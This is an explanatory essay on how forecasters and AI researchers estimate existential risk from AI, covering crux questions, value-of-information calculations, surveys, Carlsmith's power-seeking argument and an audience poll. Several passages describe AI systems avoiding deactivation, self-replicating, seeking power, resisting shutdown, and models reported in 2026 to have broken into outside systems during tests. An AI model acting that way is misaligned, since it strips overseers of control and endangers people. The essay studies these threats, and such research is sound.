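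For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimate if it did not. Write u for someone's present estimate of catastrophe, c for the chance they give the crux, y for their estimate if the crux happens and n for their estimate if it doesn't. A consistent person's two later estimates must average back to the present one:

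u = c × y + (1 − c) × n, so n = (u − c × y) / (1 − c).

Some answers broke this rule. For example, suppose someone's estimate is 1%, they give a crux a 50% chance of happening, and they would move to 5% if it happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen would have to be −3%, which is impossible. The team dropped 13 answers for inconsistency, about 2% of the total.

### Measuring how informative a crux is

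A crux is informative for someone if it has a real chance of happening and the answer would change their estimate substantially. Value of information combines the two. It uses a standard measure of the distance between an old probability p and a new one q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is how much a forecaster can expect to improve their log loss by switching from p to q if q is right. The logarithms here are to base 10. The value of information is the expected size of the change:

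VOI = c × K(y, u) + (1 − c) × K(n, u).

The largest possible value belongs to a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Rosenberg and colleagues report each crux as a share of that maximum as well. They give two examples that match the best crux of the median person in each group:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate | 25% | 1% |
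| Chance of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible value | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Both sets of figures are consistent:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.674% + 0.328% ≈ 1%.

At least half the people in each group had a crux that would give them 5% to 10% of the information a perfect oracle could. But the best crux varied from person to person, and no single question with a 2030 deadline was nearly as informative for a whole group.

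Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula's results reflect this only when divided by the maximum, which gives 4.9% for the smaller rise and 0.8% for the larger. Undivided, they are about 0.0002 and 0.0015. The share of the maximum is therefore the better guide when comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

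### How much can a skeptic expect to change?

The same averaging rule limits how likely skeptics can think it is that they will become much more worried. Let q be the chance that someone now at 0.1% will later hold 1% or more. Then

0.1% = q × (average estimate in those cases) + (1 − q) × (average estimate in all other cases).

If an expert's estimate is 0.1%, it should equal the average of the estimates the expert might hold later. Those can't be below zero, so if q is the chance of a rise to 1% or more, the average is at least q × 1%, and q is at most 10%. It can reach 10% only if the estimate drops to zero whenever it doesn't rise. If the estimate would instead halve to 0.05%, the chance of moving to 1% is (0.1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 5%.

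By the same reasoning, a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 0.5% chance to ever reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median. The limit in the other direction is very loose. Someone at 20% could give up to an 80% chance to falling to 0.1%, if they expected to become certain of catastrophe otherwise.

The rule applies to what skeptics can predict about themselves, and events may still surprise them. But it means the tiny rise in their median isn't evidence of stubbornness. A consistent person who starts at 0.1% should expect to finish most discussions with a very low estimate, whether or not they listened carefully.

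### The strongest shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Value of discrimination measures how much its answer would be expected to change the gap between them. Disagreement between estimates a and b is the distance in both directions:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

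VOD = D(now) − [p × D(if the crux happens) + (1 − p) × D(if it doesn't)].

The two people may assign different probabilities to the crux, so p is a compromise. Its odds, p / (1 − p), are the square root of the product of the two people's odds. A positive result means they expect to converge, and a negative result means they expect to move further apart.

The strongest shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, this one, in its short or long version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

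The project's median pair for this question had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes p about 22.2%.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If the evaluator makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

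Expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.6961 + 0.778 × 0.4010, or about 0.4665, a fall of about 5.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a cut in the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. They get 21.5 by applying the percentage fall on the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points gives about 21.7, so the crux is expected to narrow the gap slightly less than they report.

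If the evaluator made the finding, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, and the gap between them would widen to 30 points. They expect to converge only because the evaluator probably won't make the finding, in which case Yael would become less worried.

The expected convergence also depends on their disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If both gave it a 31.5% chance, and each person's expected later estimate still equaled their current one, the expected gap would be at least as large as it is now. Likewise, for any crux, two people can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about what it will be. Flint, a skeptic, gave this finding a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Their expected disagreement after learning the answer would be 23% smaller.

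Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time to prompt a response. Most skeptics would become more worried, but one pointed out that a model might only just meet the criteria and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

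If the finding occurred, the median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times the group's usual estimate, but they gave it only a 1% chance of occurring. If the concerned group's probabilities for the finding are right, the median value of information for skeptics is more than a hundred times what they expected.

### Each group's other leading cruxes

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, though, each group ranked one about whether people it already trusted would change their minds as the most informative. The table shows median answers to some of the other leading questions. Before the groups considered any crux, the median risk estimate was about 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among skeptics.

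| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: estimate if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
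| AI changes an election result without human direction | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

The contrast is clearest on the question of alignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance that it would be solved, but a solution would almost remove the concerned group's worry and would not change the median skeptic's view. This difference is partly because the concerned team would choose the experts who judged the solution. Skeptics paid more attention to lethal technology and to AI doing something harmful in the real world, which fits their complaint that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical.

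With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is unreliable. To see how the order changed, Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated samples from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's leading questions usually stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in roughly three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

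### Popular topics that proved weak

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, whether AI systems would write published review articles and popular apps, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the US would require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group gave the testing requirement an 80% chance and skeptics gave it 10%, but neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depended on it.

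The Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, include a simple example of a worthless crux, a question whose answer would not change the forecaster's mind. A skeptic called Eve put the chance of destructive cyberattacks that use AI at 15%, but put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

A question can be weak even if its subject is important. The other two questions without value were about instrumental convergence, which both groups thought mattered. But one of them required only four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which some participants thought would be easy to produce. Similarly, 4% growth was too close to past booms to be much evidence about AI.

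The concerned group gave a 43% chance of explosive growth, meaning growth above 15% in some year up to 2070, and skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group. This was the concerned group's most informative question, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Some saw growth on that scale as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. On balance, learning the answer would be expected to push the typical pair further apart.

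### Better questions from interviews

FRI also asked experts directly for warning signs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then described a series of events that would change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with branches showing how the probability changes if each event happens or doesn't. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

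The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the team choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set, and 11 experts answered random selections from it. The team also took ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets for comparison. The table shows the superforecasters' average share of the maximum value of information.

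| Question | Deadline | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |
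| Best question from the platforms: an effort to align superhuman AI succeeds | 2030 | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). The difference for later deadlines was about as large but not statistically significant.

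The comparison favoured the interview questions, though. The same eight superforecasters had helped choose the most promising of them, while the team chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. People often use forecasting platforms to predict events that interest them for their own sake, so there is no particular reason to expect those questions to be good indicators of extinction.

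The question about voting, movement and money ranked first among those with 2030 deadlines for both superforecasters and experts. If the event in the question happened, superforecasters would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 13.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for experts. If someone would raise their estimate 13.4-fold and their probabilities are consistent, they can give the event at most a 1 in 13.4 chance, or about 7.5%.

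This agreement is slightly more encouraging than the 2023 collaboration, where the groups' top cruxes differed, but it's weak evidence of a shared crux. McCaslin and colleagues report that one person's strongly positive view raised the question's score. Every question also had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. Otherwise, superforecasters again preferred questions about concrete harms, while experts put more weight on advanced abilities and whether developers had aligned AI.

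### Would people change their minds as they predicted?

Nobody has established that people can forecast their own reactions to events like these, and the collaboration produced some evidence that they can't do it precisely. The concerned group answered a question about growing AI disasters twice. After about ten minutes' thought, the median participant said that two such disasters by 2030 would put the chance of catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which meant the group now expected the disasters to make it less worried instead of much more worried. Even with the extra time, one person said 90% and another said 6%.

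On policy, the concerned group's hypothetical estimates can be compared with how its members actually changed their minds. The group's median estimate was 20% if the government adopted at least four of Muehlhauser's policies, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet three members had lowered their estimates during the project because of public attention and the prospect of regulation, one of them by half. Rosenberg and colleagues think these responses are inconsistent.

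They may be less inconsistent than they appear. The concerned group already gave the policies a 65% chance, so their adoption would not have been very surprising, but the public reaction in spring 2023 was a surprise. New laws might also mean that AI had become more alarming by 2030, which would cancel some of the reassurance. Still, it's hard to see why a few months of public attention should halve someone's estimate if years of policy would hardly affect it.

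People may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. Asked whether AI will avoid deactivation, a worried person may picture a system that resists governments' efforts to shut it down, while a skeptic may picture one that meets the criteria on a technicality. The wording of the strongest shared crux could cover both an AI that copies itself between computers its operators provide and one that breaks into secure data centres, which would be much harder. If both groups had seen the same event, their reactions might have been more alike than their forecasts.

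The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often break the world down in different ways, which a list of shared questions can miss. It suggests taking another person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities. A skeptic who did this with a concerned participant's reasoning might find which step they reject, even if no event before 2030 would test it.

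The conditional estimates are therefore more useful for showing what sort of evidence each side takes seriously than for predicting how much its views would change. Participants also never forecast what they would think if several cruxes happened together. Two or three alarming events in the same year could move people more than the individual answers suggest, or less if the events were closely related.

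### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

At least one crux appears to have come true already. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Under the project's rules, a panel would still have to agree that AI supplied the key pieces.

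The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so low expectations of AI's mathematical ability don't explain the skeptics' low estimates of risk. Neither group expected the result to change its risk estimate much. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% and about 24%. If either group changed its mind substantially after seeing the proof, that would be evidence against its conditional estimates.

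Corporate investment in AI has risen sharply since 2023, so the fall to a quarter of its 2021 level looks very unlikely. The strongest shared crux can still come true any time through 2030. Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Such incidents aren't enough to settle the crux, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three of the specified abilities.

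The early record is also skewed toward events that happen, because an event can happen years before its deadline but most of the cruxes can't fail until 2030. The expected convergence between Blake and Yael depends mainly on the evaluator not making its finding, so 2026 would be too early to test it fully by comparing their estimates.

Some participants did answer similar questions again. The eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had taken part in the collaboration, and afterwards they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average. In a further survey, two of them changed their estimates slightly, and the average became 0.26%. These estimates covered only extinction, while the collaboration's also included unrecoverable collapse, so we can't tell exactly how far the forecasters had moved since the discussions. The estimates also predate the events of the past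 three years.

In its forum posts up to November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced no new survey of all 22 participants. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. In the meantime, anyone can use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast extinction from AI and four of the study's most informative warning signs, and to record how likely they would think extinction was if each sign did or didn't occur.

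## Do people who hear the case for AI risk change their estimates?

Participants in the 2023 collaboration already knew most of each other's arguments, so they heard little new in eight weeks. Many AI researchers, by contrast, have worked on AI for years without hearing a careful case that it could cause an existential catastrophe. If they give low estimates only because they haven't heard that case, hearing it should raise their estimates.

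### Researchers who had thought more about the subject

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little". But on the question about five long-run outcomes, both groups gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5%, and those who had thought more gave the extremely good outcome a higher median, 15% against 10%.

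The same paper also reports a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the others. These percentages can't be right if the median was 5% in both groups, because then at most half of either group gave more than 5%. The medians fit the survey's other results better and suggest a small difference between the groups that depends on the question.

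Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI risk a lot because they are already concerned, so even a large difference wouldn't show that thinking about it makes people worry. Suppose that reading about AI risk never changes anyone's estimate, and that 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% while the other 800 put it at 5%. Half of the 200 read about the subject, but only a tenth of the 800 do. The readers are then 100 people at 20% and 80 people at 5%. Their mean estimate is 13.3%, about twice the mean of 6.8% among the 820 non-readers.

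The AI Impacts survey also had some respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Afterwards, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Nobody had asked for their opinions before they read the summary, so these answers can't show whether it persuaded anyone.

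### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested researchers' knowledge in more detail. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The 111 respondents had graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the people Field invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% of those invited by email took part.

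Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. The table gives the correlations between familiarity and agreement for three of these statements, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

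| Familiarity with | "Catastrophic risks are overstated" | "We can always turn off AIs that behave badly" | "Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

People who knew the more specialised concepts were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated or to trust that AI could be switched off. These correlations are weak, though Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. It had almost no relationship with whether people thought researchers should be concerned. 77% agreed that researchers should be,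 including many people who didn't know the concepts.

A few AI safety researchers may have produced much of this weak pattern. They knew the concepts better than the others did, and they were less likely to agree that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study. People who choose a career in AI safety learn its vocabulary, so this group could create a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

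People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew that term well.

### A randomised reading test

Field's survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. A computer randomly assigned each person one of four passages:

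- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- a warning about several dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a computer scientist
- a vivid account of the near future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an article from the magazine *Wired* about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention existential risk and served as the control.

Agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers of the warnings and readers of the *Wired* article responded similarly. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews that a short text doesn't easily change, and that some may have been defensive.

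The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each passage. The reading took less than five minutes, and respondents had just rated the same statements, so some may have repeated their answers. Field also didn't check their opinions again after they'd had time to think. Still, readers found Russell's explanation the most convincing of the four passages, and it barely changed their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for researchers' doubts, his explanation should have had a noticeable effect.

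Some readers explained why they were unconvinced. One compared a forecast of rapid AI progress to assuming that computer chips will keep shrinking until their parts are smaller than physics allows. This reader understood the argument and rejected one of its steps, so a clearer explanation of that step would probably not have helped.

### Interviews with 97 machine learning researchers

In a conversation, researchers can raise objections like that one and hear a reply. Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 92 of them came from lists of papers submitted to two leading conferences in 2021 and the other five from recommendations. Few people replied to the invitations, so the sample probably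 overrepresented people who were happy to discuss the subject. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment.

In conversations lasting 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into a precise mathematical goal, and an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal very effectively could do great harm.

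The other argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down or limiting them. An AI can have this incentive without fearing death, as long as it recognises that it can't achieve its goal once switched off.

The researchers were divided on both arguments. Some thought developers would solve alignment as part of their normal work, or would catch problems in testing before releasing a system. Others said that humans don't all share the same goals either and society copes, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. Researchers mostly responded to the shutdown argument by saying that developers would choose goals that avoided the problem, or that people or other AI systems would be supervising. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals.

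These replies are similar to what the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration said about people's ability to keep AI under control. The researchers in Gates's sample therefore raised some of the same objections without months of practice debating AI risk.

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share among all 97 researchers is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 24 out of 97, or about 25%.

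Some researchers also seem to have changed their timelines during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that humanity would never develop AI with broadly human-level abilities, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might arrive. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests these researchers had reconsidered. In Gates's experience, researchers who had never thought about timelines before were the most likely to revise them.

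### What remained after five or six months

Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, and 95% replied. 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Studies of argument exposure rarely follow people for this long, so this is the best evidence that hearing the arguments can affect machine learning researchers after the conversation ends.

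The follow-up shows less about their estimates of risk. Gates did not ask for the probability of an existential catastrophe at both dates, so we can't tell how much the estimates changed. A researcher might report a lasting effect because they now find the subject interesting or are more confident that the arguments are wrong. They might also want to be kind to Gates, who had interviewed them and was asking whether it had mattered.

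The study had no comparison group of similar researchers who had a friendly conversation about something else, so we can't tell how many people would have reported new beliefs about AI anyway after half a year of working in the field. The follow-up came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release can't explain the answers.

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes how Gates also tried to predict, from information such as demographics, which researchers would show effects months after a conversation. The process was so messy that Gates gave up on publishing the full workings and released only general conclusions.

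### Which written arguments researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then tested whether some introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers more than others. They asked randomly chosen authors from three leading AI conferences to read or watch several pieces and rate each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Each piece had 28 to 30 readers.

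Gates and Burns, in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, found the following order when they combined the three ratings:

1. blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher
2. a talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, who studies language models
3. pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell
4. an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy
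5. a report by Joseph Carlsmith, also an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They criticised the others as philosophical or speculative, with too little empirical evidence. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular in the effective altruism movement, so its members may have been recommending material that machine learning researchers particularly disliked.

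But a piece can be popular because it avoids the controversial part of the subject. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts contained little about alignment and no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with everything in them and keep the same estimate. One commenter suggested asking participants how much each piece had changed their minds. The study didn't include that question or any later follow-up.

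Because each piece had a different author, length and subject, the study can't show why people preferred some to others. Researchers may have trusted Steinhardt and Bowman because they recognised them as colleagues. To test this, Gates and Burns could have shown the same text under different names. Gates thought status probably mattered, but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers for such an experiment.

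### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

Carlsmith's report has had unusually thorough reviews, though it may have come last in that test. It presents the case for existential catastrophe by 2070 as six premises, so readers can say exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them to get about 5%. He called this estimate "highly-unstable" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

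Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report and estimate the same probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists 12 public reviews. The reviewers included AI safety researchers, philosophers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. They had all read the same long argument, but they reached different conclusions and had different objections. Carlsmith published each reviewer's probabilities with a summary of their main objections.

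One reviewer was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report well reasoned and agreed with its conclusion, but objected to its method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps.

The reviews show that people can read the same argument and still disagree. We can't tell whether the argument changed anyone's estimate, because nobody asked the reviewers for their probabilities before they read the report. Their estimates could have started much further apart, or the report could have left them unchanged.

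### What superforecasters made of the premises

Open Philanthropy later paid $231,000 for a review by superforecasters working with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Twenty-one of them studied the report and wrote reviews. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), they first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team on an online platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They could make final changes in May 2023. Good Judgment classed some of the superforecasters as AI experts, but unlike in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters didn't debate outside experts.

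The table shows the probabilities and what they come to when multiplied together up to each step.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build advanced AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
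| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises. After four steps, the products are fairly close, at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so both thought there was a serious chance that power-seeking AI would do enormous damage. Nearly all of the difference between their final estimates comes from the last two steps. With Carlsmith's probabilities for those two steps and their own for the rest, the superforecasters' final estimate would have been 4%.

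The superforecasters accepted more readily than Carlsmith did that AI will advance quickly and that alignment is difficult. Someone who saw only their much lower total estimate would have missed this agreement and might have tried to persuade them of both points. The fifth premise matters most, because the superforecasters thought people would very probably regain control after a disaster.

Carlsmith considers the last premise partly a question of ethics. Two people could imagine the same future, in which AI has permanently taken control but perhaps built something valuable, and disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe. Forecasting skill doesn't settle that disagreement, which gave him another reason not to adopt the superforecasters' number.

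The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because multiplying medians can give a different answer from taking the median of each person's total. Suppose three people estimate two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Person B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
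| Person C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The product of the two medians is 4%, but the median product is 9%, even though each person multiplied correctly.

Splitting the question into steps can also bias individual answers, a problem critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone thinks each of six premises is 90% likely, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If caution leads them to say 80% each time, it falls to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. They may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. Good Judgment therefore asked the superforecasters whether the probabilities they got by multiplying differed from the estimates they would have given directly.

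The 1% estimate is higher than the 0.38% median that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, even though its deadline is earlier. Studying a detailed argument might have made superforecasters more worried, but other differences could also explain the gap. Carlsmith's question includes futures in which people survive without power, the participants weren't the same, and GPT-4 came out shortly before the final update.

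The project can't isolate the effect of the team discussion either. New forecasters joined after the first stage, so a change in the median could reflect their opinions. People could reconsider again in the May 2023 update, but it came after more argument and news, so it wasn't a separate check on whether earlier changes had lasted.

### Did the reviews persuade Carlsmith?

Carlsmith was exposed to the reviewers' arguments too. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, notes that he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% about a year after writing it. He later moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' lower estimates in response to them. He hadn't found their written reasons very convincing, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider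 the risk lower than he does.

That last reason follows from the same averaging rule that limited how far the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration could expect to move. Suppose Carlsmith's estimate was 10% and he thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would give lower numbers. If similar or higher numbers would have raised his estimate to 14%, then lower numbers should reduce it to 9%:

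0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%.

Carlsmith accepts the argument that he wouldn't have to change his estimate much, because the result was what he expected. He thinks he would have considered lower numbers more likely, although he didn't write down a forecast beforehand.

He also suspects that skilled forecasters' main advantage may be in how much weight they give each consideration. People can explain their reasons in a review, but it's harder to explain why one reason should count twice as much as another. If he is right, someone who reads a forecaster's arguments may miss the most useful part of the forecaster's judgement.

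### A public audience at Harvard

People who attended a talk on AI risk at Harvard University in March 2026 changed their estimates more clearly. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, basing his talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

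Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first poll and 113 answered the second. The main results cover the 89 people whose answers to the two polls could be matched. Half of them worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and 9% were faculty or academic researchers, so this was mainly a study of the public.

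People in the poll estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look much larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as moving from 50% to 70%. The median answer moved up one range, but most people didn't change their answer.

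The effect depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The ten people in the last row considered themselves experts, but nobody checked whether they had done research on AI. Only two of them changed their answer, so the apparent fall could easily be chance.

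The simplest explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had included them in their first estimates, while newcomers were hearing something new. But the groups started with similar estimates. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates, those who had heard the most should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades as people hear objections, or perhaps people with little knowledge attend an event like this only if they are already worried. The poll doesn't show which is right.

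People also rated their familiarity only after the event. Those who found the talk surprising might have decided that they had known very little before, and those who found it unconvincing might have felt more like experts. This could explain part of the pattern.

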